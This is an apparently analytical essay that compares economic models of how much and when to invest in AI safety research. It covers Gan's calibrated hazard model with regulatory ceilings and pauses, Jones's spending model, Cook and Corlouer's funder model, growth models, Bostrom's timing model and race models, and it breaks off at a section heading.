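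Gan estimates $a$ from the worked example that the AI Futures Project gave alongside its pacing options. In the group's preferred option, outside assessors with employee-level access estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it. In the example, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and the cap cuts the risk of AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. Gan therefore sets the deadline at one year.

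None of these figures measures research productivity, so Gan has to interpret the 40 percent as the result of a hypothetical 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. During the pause, safety research continues at its usual share and compute stays constant. Development then proceeds as it would have without the pause.

A 75 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent chance to 0.511. The earliest model has an operating danger of 0.00235 a month, which research reduces as the pause goes on. Productivity therefore has to satisfy

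$$1.386\,e^{-12a} + 0.00235\,\frac{1-e^{-12a}}{a} = 0.511.$$

The second term, the danger of waiting, is only 0.018, so nearly all the improvement must come from knowledge. A year of research must therefore multiply later danger by about 0.36. This gives $a = 0.086$ per month, so each month of research at the usual share reduces all later danger by 8.3 percent. The table shows what this implies for other shares.

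| Safety share | Learning multiplier | Later danger removed each month | Months to halve the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 4.2% | 16.1 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.3% | 8.0 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 13.0% | 5.0 |
| 55% | 2.16 | 17.0% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 21.0% | 2.9 |

The weak point of this calculation is that Gan credits the entire improvement from the pause to a year of research. Gan acknowledges in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that this reading makes safety research look productive. The AI Futures Project described the pause as a system of regulation, and expected much of the benefit to come from things other than extra research time. Under a risk cap, companies would have reason to choose safer but less efficient designs, pay for better monitoring and withdraw models that misbehave. If half of the fall in cumulative hazard came from these other measures,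 the same calculation would give 3.3 percent a month instead of 8.3.

The rest of the calibration also mixes borrowed judgments with assumptions. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) lists the 5 percent safety share and both halves in the learning formula as assumed, and describes the AI Futures Project's figures as judgments used for illustration.

### How much research a ceiling requires

In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up AI research, so capability takes 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish. Those last three months contain three quarters of the cumulative hazard. At full speed, the catastrophe rate climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20 per month.

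The regulator's ceiling is 0.049 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent each. Gan chose this level so that companies that slow down just enough to comply finish exactly a year late. Companies going at full speed would exceed the ceiling from month 13.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's operating danger would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Step hazard adds to this, but a company could in principle avoid most of it by advancing very slowly at the end. The company cannot avoid the operating danger, so safety knowledge has to reduce it by a factor of 57, which takes 5.8 halvings.

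Even with all compute in safety research, a halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity. The shortest possible takeoff, $T$, is therefore

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2.82/0.049)}{a\,y(1)} = \frac{4.05}{0.086\times 2.74} \approx 17.2 \text{ months}.$$

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay, which is more than the minimum time needed at the fitted research productivity. But that minimum grows in inverse proportion to productivity. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, the minimum exceeds 30 months and the regulator cannot keep both promises. Pausing earlier or later makes no difference, because the required knowledge cannot be produced any faster.

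A regulator who can't rule out productivity of half the fitted value could choose a looser ceiling. At that productivity, 30 months of all-out research would lower the final model's operating danger to about 0.082 a month, so the regulator couldn't safely promise a lower ceiling. If productivity might be close to zero, the regulator can't guarantee any ceiling below 2.82.

The figure of 0.57 rests on assumptions that favor the regulator: that a company puts all its compute into safety for 30 months yet still manages to develop the final model, and that the pause interpretation is correct. With the lower estimate of 3.3 percent a month, and the 75 percent risk and the ceiling unchanged, research with all the company's compute would need about 34 months. The company in Gan's scenario would then miss the deadline at the scenario's own best estimate of productivity.

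The result is much less sensitive to the probability of catastrophe. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the risk of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent. The necessary productivity is still 0.57 of the fitted value when the starting risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. A regulator who kept the ceiling at 0.049 would have an easier task. A slower, 36-month takeoff reduces the necessary productivity only to 0.50, because it allows more time for research but the final model in that version also starts out about three times as dangerous.

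### Learning first and developing later

Gan also looks for a policy that fulfills both promises. In "learn-then-replay", a company stops developing AI for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the full-speed path exactly, but 12 months later.

This works because compute quadruples during the year. At full speed, capability research takes half of all compute. A year later, an eighth of the total is the same number of chips, so the company can match its original progress month by month. In the most cautious version, the other seven eighths go to safety research, and customers get none until takeoff is over.

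The learning multiplier is 2.74 during the first year and 2.59 during the following 18 months. By the end, the company has learned as much as it would in

$$12 \times 2.74 + 18 \times 2.59 \approx 79.5$$

months at the usual share. It needs slightly more knowledge than the minimum calculation suggested. Because it develops the final model at full pace, it faces step hazard as well, and in Gan's scenario this doubles the danger. Counting one extra halving, the requirement is $4.05 + 0.69 = 4.74$. Dividing by 79.5 gives a productivity of 0.060 a month, or 0.69 of the fitted value.

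The regulator can make both promises if productivity is certain to be at least 0.69 times the fitted value, but not if it might be below 0.57 times. Between those values, Gan has neither a policy that works nor a proof that none exists. If the company kept safety research at 5 percent after the first year, leaving more compute for customers, the policy would need productivity of at least 1.08 times the fitted value.

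Learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69 and a 2 percent chance at the fitted productivity. The ceiling alone does not guarantee risks this low. A company could stay just below it for all 30 months, which would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed with no regulation.

### Changing the assumptions

Gan compares several rules under different assumptions about safety research, and the table covers three of them. Compute floors limit capability research to a small share of compute throughout and give safety 25 percent in the main scenario. The pause lasts a year and moves research compute into safety. Under the ceiling, companies run at full speed until they reach the limit, then slow down just enough to stay there, moving the freed compute into safety. In every row, the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75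 percent, and Gan adjusts each rule so that it causes about a year of delay.

| Assumption about safety research | Risk with compute floors | Risk with a pause | Risk with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 16% | 20% | 65% |
| Half as productive | 40% | 40% | 96% |
| Productivity triples as AI advances | 12% | 20% | 10% |
| Half of knowledge carries over to the final model | 28% | 33% | 77% |
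| The amount of compute counts, not the share | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| A quarter of the danger comes after takeoff | 15% | 21% | 55% |
| Operating danger continues in full after takeoff | 11% | 20% | 23% |

In the main scenario, the ceiling performs poorly because the delay comes at the end. Companies move quickly through the first 13 months, then spend about 17 months at the ceiling with highly capable models in operation. Those 17 months account for 0.83 of the cumulative hazard of 1.04. When research is half as productive, companies have to go even slower, and the result is worse than having no rule.

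The AI Futures Project prefers a risk cap for almost the opposite reason. It argues that time late in takeoff is the most valuable, because smarter AI systems can help with alignment. In Gan's table, the cap does slightly better than the compute floors if the productivity of safety research triples over the takeoff period. The choice between these rules therefore depends a good deal on whether better AI makes safety research more productive.

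### Share or amount of compute

In Gan's main scenario, only the safety share affects learning, so a company with a hundred times its rival's compute would learn at the same speed if both had the same safety share.

This might be reasonable if experiments on larger models need proportionally more compute, but it is harder to defend if safety teams use their compute to run AI researchers.

Gan's variant keeps the half of learning that needs no compute and makes the other half grow with the square root of the amount used. The fitted value of $a$ does not change, because compute stood still during the pause that Gan used to estimate it. At the usual share, learning is 1.9 times as fast by month 18 as it was at the start. With all compute in safety research, the requirement for the final model becomes

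$$a\left[0.5\,T + 38.7\left(2^{T/12}-1\right)\right] \ge 4.05.$$

If the dangers don't change, the minimum falls from 17.2 months to about 12.5, and the required research productivity falls from 0.57 to about 0.24 of the fitted value. Low productivity also matters less. Halving it raises the minimum to about 20 months, compared with 34 when only the share counts, because the company can wait for more compute.

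A regulator could reach different conclusions from the same risk estimates, depending on whether the model measures safety compute as a share or an amount. At half the fitted productivity, the two promises are incompatible if the model uses the share, but this calculation no longer rules out keeping both if it uses the amount.

### When each halving gets harder

Gan assumes that the sixth halving of the danger takes no more work than the first. This would be surprising in a field where researchers fix the easiest problems first. If each halving took 20 percent longer than the one before, starting from 2.9 months, the 5.8 halvings would take 28 months instead of 17.2. That would use nearly the whole 30 months before the company spent any compute on development.

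Better tools might instead reduce the investment needed for later halvings. The exponential rule does not determine which happens, because it only describes how a unit of knowledge affects the danger. How much investment it takes to produce that unit is a separate assumption, and in the main scenario Gan keeps that amount constant.

### Knowledge that does not carry over

Learn-then-replay depends on early lessons still being useful for much stronger AI. For example, a company might spend a year studying a model that has only just automated coding, then rely on the results when it builds one that outperforms human experts.

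In one variant, knowledge loses value as capability advances:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,y(s) - d\,S\,\frac{dF}{dt}$$

Safety knowledge goes out of date as AI progresses, not as time passes, so none is lost during a pause. With $d = \ln 2$, half of what a company knows at the start of takeoff is still useful at the end. At this value of $d$, learn-then-replay requires 1.07 times the fitted productivity, up from 0.69, and fails in the scenario it was designed for.

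The minimum for any policy moves the other way, from 0.57 to 0.49. This drop is misleading because the calculation ignores the loss of knowledge. The minimum falls because Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent, and if companies retain less knowledge, the AI itself must be less dangerous to produce the same risk. The gap between what is proven impossible and what is shown to work becomes much wider, so a regulator would know less about whether the two promises are compatible.

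### Danger after takeoff

The main scenario excludes danger after AI reaches the final level, on the grounds that an AI that capable, if still under control, could help align its successors. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent also covers only the takeoff period.

This assumption keeps the total risk well below certainty. At full speed, the final model's operating danger is about 0.60 a month, after allowing for what companies have learned. If that danger continued after takeoff and declined only through ordinary safety research, at 8.3 percent a month, it would eventually add about 7 (0.60/0.086) to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, making catastrophe almost certain.

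In the variants with continuing danger, Gan scales everything down so that the total remains 75 percent. Knowledge that arrives late in takeoff becomes more valuable because it protects the whole period afterwards. The ceiling therefore leaves a 23 percent risk when operating danger continues in full, compared with 65 percent in the main scenario. The compute floors still do better, at 11 percent.

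### A risk that money cannot remove

In Gan's model, enough research can bring the danger as close to zero as anyone likes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also makes risk fall exponentially, but only down to a floor. If $X$ is total spending, measured in years of gross domestic product (GDP), the formula is

$$R = (1-\phi)\,R_0 + \phi\,R_0\,e^{-\alpha X}.$$

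Here $R_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\phi$ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and $\alpha$ is the effectiveness of spending. (Jones writes the risk as δ and measures spending per person.) The risk never falls below $(1-\phi)R_0$, however large $X$ becomes.

In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in a single event after ten years. Half of this risk is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, so $\alpha$ is $\ln 2$. The benefit includes only the lives of people already alive, valued at \$10 million each, the figure American government agencies typically use. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth \$100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

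The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Total spending comes to 1.58 years of GDP, and the risk falls to

$$0.5\% + 0.5\% \times 2^{-1.58} \approx 0.67\%.$$

That is an enormous sum for a reduction of a third of a percentage point. Jones finds it less strange given that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during Covid-19, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

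| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% | 0.62% |
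| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget rises and then falls as safety research becomes more effective. It is 7.2 percent of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove a fifth of the removable risk, 15.8 percent if it would remove half, and 12.5 percent if it would remove four fifths. Ineffective research is not worth much money, and very effective research does not require as much. Learning that safety research is more productive than expected could therefore be a reason to spend either more or less.

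Spending nothing can also be best, if the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar brings about three dollars of benefit at baseline, but it would bring about 60 cents if spending were five times less effective.

Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the main parameters at random. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable fraction from none to all, and the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Stanford GSB (2026) presented the result as a case for spending at least 1 percent of American GDP, more than \$310 billion a year. About two-thirds of the simulations support that, but the proportion depends on ranges that Jones chose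 without data on what safety spending achieves.

Jones's model has no stock of knowledge that builds up over time. Society chooses one level of spending for the whole period, and only the total affects the risk at the end, so a dollar spent in the first year reduces that risk exactly as much as a dollar spent in the tenth. The model can be used to calculate how much spending on protection is worthwhile, but it cannot represent early research protecting later systems, knowledge going out of date, or the danger of operating AI while researchers are still learning.

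Gan's model represents all of these, though the main scenario leaves out knowledge loss. None of its variants has a floor, meaning a level of danger that research cannot reduce. Even a low floor could keep the final model above the ceiling of 0.049 a month, which is about 1.7 percent of that model's unprotected operating danger. If research could not remove 2 percent of that danger, 0.056 a month would always remain, regardless of time or compute.

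## When to spend, and what to give up for it

Models that treat safety research as accumulating can differ widely on the best time to spend. Early research has the advantage of protecting every later year. Spending later has advantages too, because savings earn a return, richer societies can afford more caution, and researchers may learn faster once they have stronger AI to study. Much also depends on what people have to give up for safety, which may be later grants, services to customers, consumption, or years spent waiting.

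### A charity with savings

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a single funder controls all the charitable money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over AI development (through policy or personal connections, for instance), or invest the money and spend it later. Write $M$ for money, $N$ for influence, and $I_S$ and $I_N$ for yearly spending on research and on influence. Then

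$$\frac{dM}{dt} = rM - I_S - I_N$$

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = I_S^{\,p}\,S^{q} - \delta S$$

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = c(t)\,I_N^{\,p_N}\,N^{q_N} - \delta_N N$$

The second line is the knowledge equation from earlier with $a = 1$, although here $S$ also covers skilled researchers and safe models that the funder controls. Influence follows the same rule, except that $c(t)$ falls over time as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers. (Cook and Corlouer write $R$ for research, η for $p$ and α for $q$.)

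Research and influence together make up preparedness, $Z$, through the same kind of formula that Whitfill and Wu use for compute and labour. If AGI arrives at time $t$, the chance that it goes well is

$$Q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-l(Z - Z_0)}}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve. The chance is 50 percent when preparedness reaches $Z_0$, and an extra unit of preparedness helps most near that point and little far above or below it. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximizes $Q$ on average over the dates when AGI might arrive, discounted by 2 percent a year for other disasters that could make the work useless.

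Cook supplied the numbers alone, after "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more":

| Input | Guess in October 2022 |
|---|---|
| Money available | \$4 billion |
| Growth of unspent money | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% |
| Returns to research spending | $p = 0.3$, so doubling it yields 23% more |
| Returns to influence spending | $p_N = 0.2$, so doubling it yields 15% more |
| Effect of past work | None for research ($q = 0$), some help for influence ($q_N = 0.3$) |
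| Depreciation | 3% a year for research, 25% for influence |
| Influence per dollar | 60% of its 2015 level, eventually 2% |

These inputs are now out of date. Just over half of the wealth behind the \$4 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. The median forecast for AGI on the website Metaculus was then 2040.

The next table gives the best average spending for 2022 to 2030, as a rough share of the funder's capital each year. Funders at the time were spending at most 3 percent.

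| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI most likely around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The harder the safety problem is, the faster a funder should spend if AGI is near, and the more it should save if AGI is decades away. This is probably because of the S-curve. Over decades, a funder can let its money grow until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but it has no later chance to use the money if AGI is near.

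A stripped-down case shows how saving and diminishing returns pull against each other. Suppose the funder pays only for research, loses no knowledge, and knows that AGI will arrive in exactly $T$ years. A dollar saved for $t$ years becomes $e^{rt}$ dollars. But with $p$ below 1, each further dollar in the same year achieves less than the one before. The funder does best when a dollar of today's money buys the same amount of extra research at every date, which requires

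$$p\,I^{\,p-1}e^{rt} = \text{constant}.$$

Spending must therefore grow at the rate $r/(1-p)$. With a return of 8.5 percent and $p = 0.3$, this is about 12 percent a year. A funder with eight years left would start by spending 11 percent of capital a year, and one with 18 years left would start at 4 percent. If diminishing returns were weaker, with $p = 0.75$, the eight-year funder would start at only 4 percent, because concentrating the work in the last few years would waste less. In Cook and Corlouer's full model, weaker diminishing returns favour faster spending instead. I suspect this is because more productive money makes it possible to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

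With Cook's guesses, the discounted chance of success is 0.32. A tenth of the money would cut it to 0.09, and ten times as much would raise it to 0.67. The chance would also rise by 36 percent if funders had six months' warning before AGI and could spend a tenth of their money in that time. In the model, it is best for funders who will get such a warning to spend faster beforehand as well, rather than hold more money back for it.

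Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research by everyone else. This hardly matters if outsiders do very little, but if they do a lot, the funder's schedule makes little difference. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI and that better AI doesn't speed up safety research, though users can adjust the inputs to imitate that speedup. It keeps the returns to spending constant, although funders in 2022 were short of good projects and of people to vet them. The model has about 40 inputs, and the software does not always find the best schedule. Still, the main conclusion depends less on the exact inputs than this might suggest, since the best spending rate was above the actual rate in every cell of the table.

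### Taking compute from customers

An AI company can't save this month's compute for later. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks which other uses safety research should take compute from, and when. At full speed, half of the company's compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe, again allowing at most a year's delay, but also limits how much service customers lose.

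Gan values services as model quality times the square root of the compute that customers get. In the main case, customers can lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. Their share of compute can then fall from 45 to 35.2 percent, since $\sqrt{35.2/45}$ is about 0.885. This lets the safety share rise from 5 to 14.8 percent. Capability research still gets half of the compute, so every model arrives on time.

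The company can do much better by moving its safety research forward:

| Use of the same service budget | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, no extra safety research | 75% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for safety at first, then 5% | 52% |
| Safety share adjusted in twelve steps | 51% |

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the twelve-step schedule lowers it to 14 percent. The cumulative hazard falls by about 49 percent in both cases. These figures use the same calibration as Gan's other results, so they depend on the same optimistic assumptions about research.

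Early research is worth more because it protects against all the danger still to come. Call that remaining hazard $A$. Another point of safety compute reduces it by an amount proportional to $A/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the safety share. Another point for customers, whose share is $u$, is worth an amount proportional to $v/\sqrt{u}$, where $v$ grows with the company's total compute and the quality of its models. On the best schedule, the regulator can gain nothing by moving a point from one use to the other, so

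$$\frac{s}{u} \propto \left(\frac{A}{v}\right)^2.$$

Remaining hazard falls as takeoff proceeds, while compute grows eightfold and quality tenfold. If no minimum share applied, the growth in $v$ alone would cut the ratio of safety to customer compute more than seventyfold over 18 months. In the twelve-step schedule, more than a third of compute goes to safety at the start, and the share returns to 5 percent by the time capability reaches its halfway point.

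### Taking compute from capability research

The company could instead take the compute from capability research. This delays every later model, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one. The company also runs each model for longer, and customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when takeoff ends.

How much that last delay costs depends on whether customers can use the compute when it becomes free. Gan compares the two sources at the point where safety already has 14.8 percent:

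| Source of one more point of safety compute | Cut in cumulative hazard | Loss of takeoff services | Hazard cut per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

A point taken from capability research always reduces the hazard more here than a point taken from customers, by about a quarter. But if customers could take up all the freed compute, they would have 95 percent of the total after takeoff, so they would lose a lot by waiting, and the loss is smaller when the extra point comes directly from them. If their share would stay at 45 percent, the loss is smaller when the point comes from capability research. The losses are equal when customers would end up with 63.5 percent.

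This threshold varies widely under reasonable assumptions. If the value customers place on compute grows with its fourth root instead of its square root, it is better to take compute from capability research than from customers, whatever happens after takeoff. The same is true if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute. Gan estimates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That points towards slowing capability research, though the figure includes free users and some safety work.

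A more ambitious regulator should also slow capability research. Once customers have given up about 30 percent of their takeoff services, they have so little compute left that taking more would hurt them a great deal. With a budget of 69 percent, the best schedule that leaves capability research alone gives a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Cutting capability research as well lowers that to 21 percent, even if customers can use all the freed compute.

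Low research productivity has the opposite effect. At a tenth of the fitted value, slowing capability research mostly prolongs the time people spend with dangerous models, so customers should provide the compute in either case. But within a moderate range, productivity affects how low the risk can go much more than it affects the best division of compute. Gan tested constant shares under 13 assumptions about safety research. In the ten where safety work did not also advance capability, a rule fixed in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice with full information. Where safety work did advance capability, the gap reached 5.9 points. Finding out whether safety research also speeds up AI would therefore help this decision more than a better estimate of its productivity.

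### Why a growing economy can favour later safety

Growth economists have tended to find that safety's share of effort should rise over time. In Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), society divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As people get richer, a little more consumption adds less to their welfare, while an extra year of life remains valuable. Research then shifts towards saving lives, even though this slows growth. Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in 2020, in an early version of his paper with Trammell. His model divides scientists between raising consumption and adding to a stock of safety technology.

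In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a simpler choice. Society could consume $A$, its level of technology (not the remaining hazard above), but decides to consume only $Ax$, where $x$ is between 0 and 1. The catastrophe rate is

$$c = k\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},$$

so technology makes the world more dangerous and restraint makes it safer. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, and suppose that the value of an extra unit of consumption falls with the square of consumption. If survival has a constant value $V$, society should restrain itself until the consumption it loses is worth as much as the danger it avoids:

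$$A\,(Ax)^{-2} = 2kAxV, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x^3 = \frac{1}{2kVA^2}.$$

At low levels of technology this gives an $x$ above 1, which is impossible, so society consumes everything it can and the catastrophe rate doubles each time technology does. Once restraint becomes worthwhile, a further eightfold rise in technology cuts $x$ from 1 to a quarter, which means society gives up three quarters of what it could consume for safety. Consumption still doubles over that period, but the catastrophe rate halves.

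The result depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. If that value fell only in proportion to the rise in consumption, the catastrophe rate in this example would level off but never decline.

Gan gives three reasons why the timing runs the other way during takeoff:

- The service budget gives a unit of lost service the same weight in month 18 as in month one, whereas in the growth models lost consumption matters less as people get richer.
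- Danger ends with takeoff, so late research has little left to protect.
- Learning depends on the safety share and not on the amount of compute, but by the end the same share takes up eight times as many chips that customers could have used.

If safety learning grew with the square root of compute, the third effect would disappear. Rising productivity could also make later research more worthwhile, but only if it rose more than 3.2-fold during takeoff, because better models also make compute more valuable to customers. The two kinds of advice are compatible in any case, because a society could devote more to safety over several decades of growth and still do most of its safety research in the first months of an 18-month takeoff.

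Growth models have been used to argue for faster technological growth as well as for safety spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high, partly because faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. They also give an example where this fails. Suppose safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast technology grows, and the catastrophe rate is $A/(1+t)^2$, where $A$ is the level of technology. If $A$ grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the catastrophe rate summed over all future time is 2, which leaves a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If $A$ grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain. If safety research is largely sequential, this example should be more relevant to AI than the general result.

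Governments may also not act like the careful planner in these models. In a 2019 online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. If so, countries would spend their wealth on safety only after rivals had learned to cooperate.

### Waiting for safer AI

Other models treat safety progress as something that comes with time, and ask how long to wait before deploying a superintelligent system. The simplest version weighs the danger of deployment against the danger of living without it. Suppose some other disaster, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, could end civilisation at a rate $m$ a year, and superintelligence would remove that threat. Deploying it after $t$ years carries a risk of $P = P_0e^{-rt}$. The chance of coming through both dangers is

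$$e^{-mt}\left(1 - P_0e^{-rt}\right).$$

A short further wait of $dt$ costs $m(1-P)\,dt$ of this chance and gains $rP\,dt$, leaving aside the common factor $e^{-mt}$. The best moment comes when these are equal:

$$P^{*} = \frac{m}{m+r}.$$

If deployment risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the risk of other disasters is 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is about 38 years, when deployment risk will be 0.9 percent. If the risk of other disasters is 1 percent a year, the best wait drops to 17 years and the acceptable deployment risk rises to 9 percent. A government that feared for its own survival might use the 1 percent rate and deploy when the risk was still far too great for humanity as a whole.

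Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the same structure but counts only the remaining lifespans of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Waiting is then very costly, because people who die in the meantime miss the benefit. With $m_0 = 1/40$ and $m_1 = 1/1400$ as the death rates before and after, it is best to deploy when the risk has fallen to

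$$P^{*} = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

| Yearly fall in deployment risk | Deploy once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

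Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour short delays. Waiting achieves little when progress is slow, and a short wait captures most of the benefit when it is fast. The longest delays are optimal when progress is at intermediate speeds or the starting risk is extreme.

Bostrom's model has no safety budget, but its table suggests what one could do. With a starting risk of 50 percent, if extra research raised yearly safety progress from 0.1 to 10 percent, the best choice would change from deploying immediately to waiting more than nine years. Raising progress further to 50 percent would shorten the wait to under four years and cut the risk accepted at deployment from 19 to 3.4 percent. Research and delay therefore make each other more valuable at first, but as progress gets faster, research starts to replace delay.

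Safety progress need not be steady. Bostrom expects only moderate gains before AGI exists, because researchers can't yet study the system that matters. Once it exists but before it is fully deployed, they can test it directly and use it in their research. In one scenario, risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that. A starting risk of 50 percent would then fall to 35, 26 and 20 percent by the end of the first three phases. The best pause tends to end just as progress slows. In this scenario, with allowances for discounting, better lives after AGI and risk aversion, it lasts 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more.

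If people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, it would often be best to do so and pause afterwards, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally take five years, with risk falling by 5 percent a year before it arrives. For a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan in Bostrom's calculations is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

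Bostrom's advice is nearly the reverse of Gan's, which is to learn first and develop later. In Bostrom's basic model, an advanced system does no harm while researchers study it before deployment. In Gan's model, the system is most dangerous during that period, and lessons from weaker systems are just as useful as lessons from advanced ones. If AGI doubled the background death rate before its full deployment, Bostrom's pauses would shorten, though usually not by much. The choice between an early and a late pause depends on how much researchers learn from weaker models and how safely a company can contain a strong one. Experiments could partly settle both questions.

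The strongest objections to Bostrom's model concern what it leaves out. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides longer and better lives, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that the paper's ethical view is only one part of a fuller ethics, and that people's love for their ageing parents favours earlier deployment.

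The reply is fair within its scope, but the omission greatly changes the numbers. The model treats a 19 percent chance that everyone dies like the certain death of a random 19 percent of people, though these outcomes are very different for anyone who cares about future generations. With the same 10 percent yearly progress, replacing individual death rates with an extinction rate of 0.1 percent a year lengthens the wait from 9 to 38 years. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up for a sudden jump later. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

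### When rivals set the pace

All these schedules assume that someone can choose the pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies race beneath a rising safety threshold, and each chooses its own pace. Suppose the more advanced company's capability stands at 10 and rises by 3 a year, while the threshold stands at 16 and rises by 1. The company has no reason to slow down until its capability reaches the threshold, after three years. From then on, it can avoid danger only by slowing to 1 a year, which is hard if its rival may not slow down.

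Competition can also reduce the flow of safety research itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) model a race in which firms decide once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. As Gan notes, they also consider what a single planner would choose. A toy example shows why the planner's choice might differ from the firms'. Suppose several equal firms share a fixed amount of compute. Suppose also that the chance that AI turns out safe equals the fraction of all compute that goes to safety, and that each firm's reward is the compute it uses for capabilities multiplied by that chance.

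A single firm would put half its compute into safety, because $s(1-s)$ is highest when $s$ is one half. With $n$ firms, each gives up its own compute to do safety research but shares the benefit with the rest, so the safety share falls to $1/(n+1)$. Two firms would each put a third of their compute into safety, and three firms a quarter. If knowledge grew in proportion to safety compute, three competing firms would have half as much knowledge on any given date as a single firm would.

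A rule requiring all three firms to spend half their compute on safety would raise each firm's expected reward by a third. But a firm that secretly spent nothing on safety while the others complied could raise its own expected reward by another third, and the chance that AI turned out safe would drop from 50 to 33 percent.

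## What evidence there is on the productivity of safety research

The models' recommendations depend heavily on how much protection a month of safety research provides, and, as Gan writes, nobody has measured this in units of hazard. The 8.3 percent a month in Gan's scenario is fitted to a judgment about a regulatory regime, so it isn't evidence about the productivity of research. Gan also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. That may well be right, but it doesn't give regulators a figure they can use.

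### Why nobody can measure it directly

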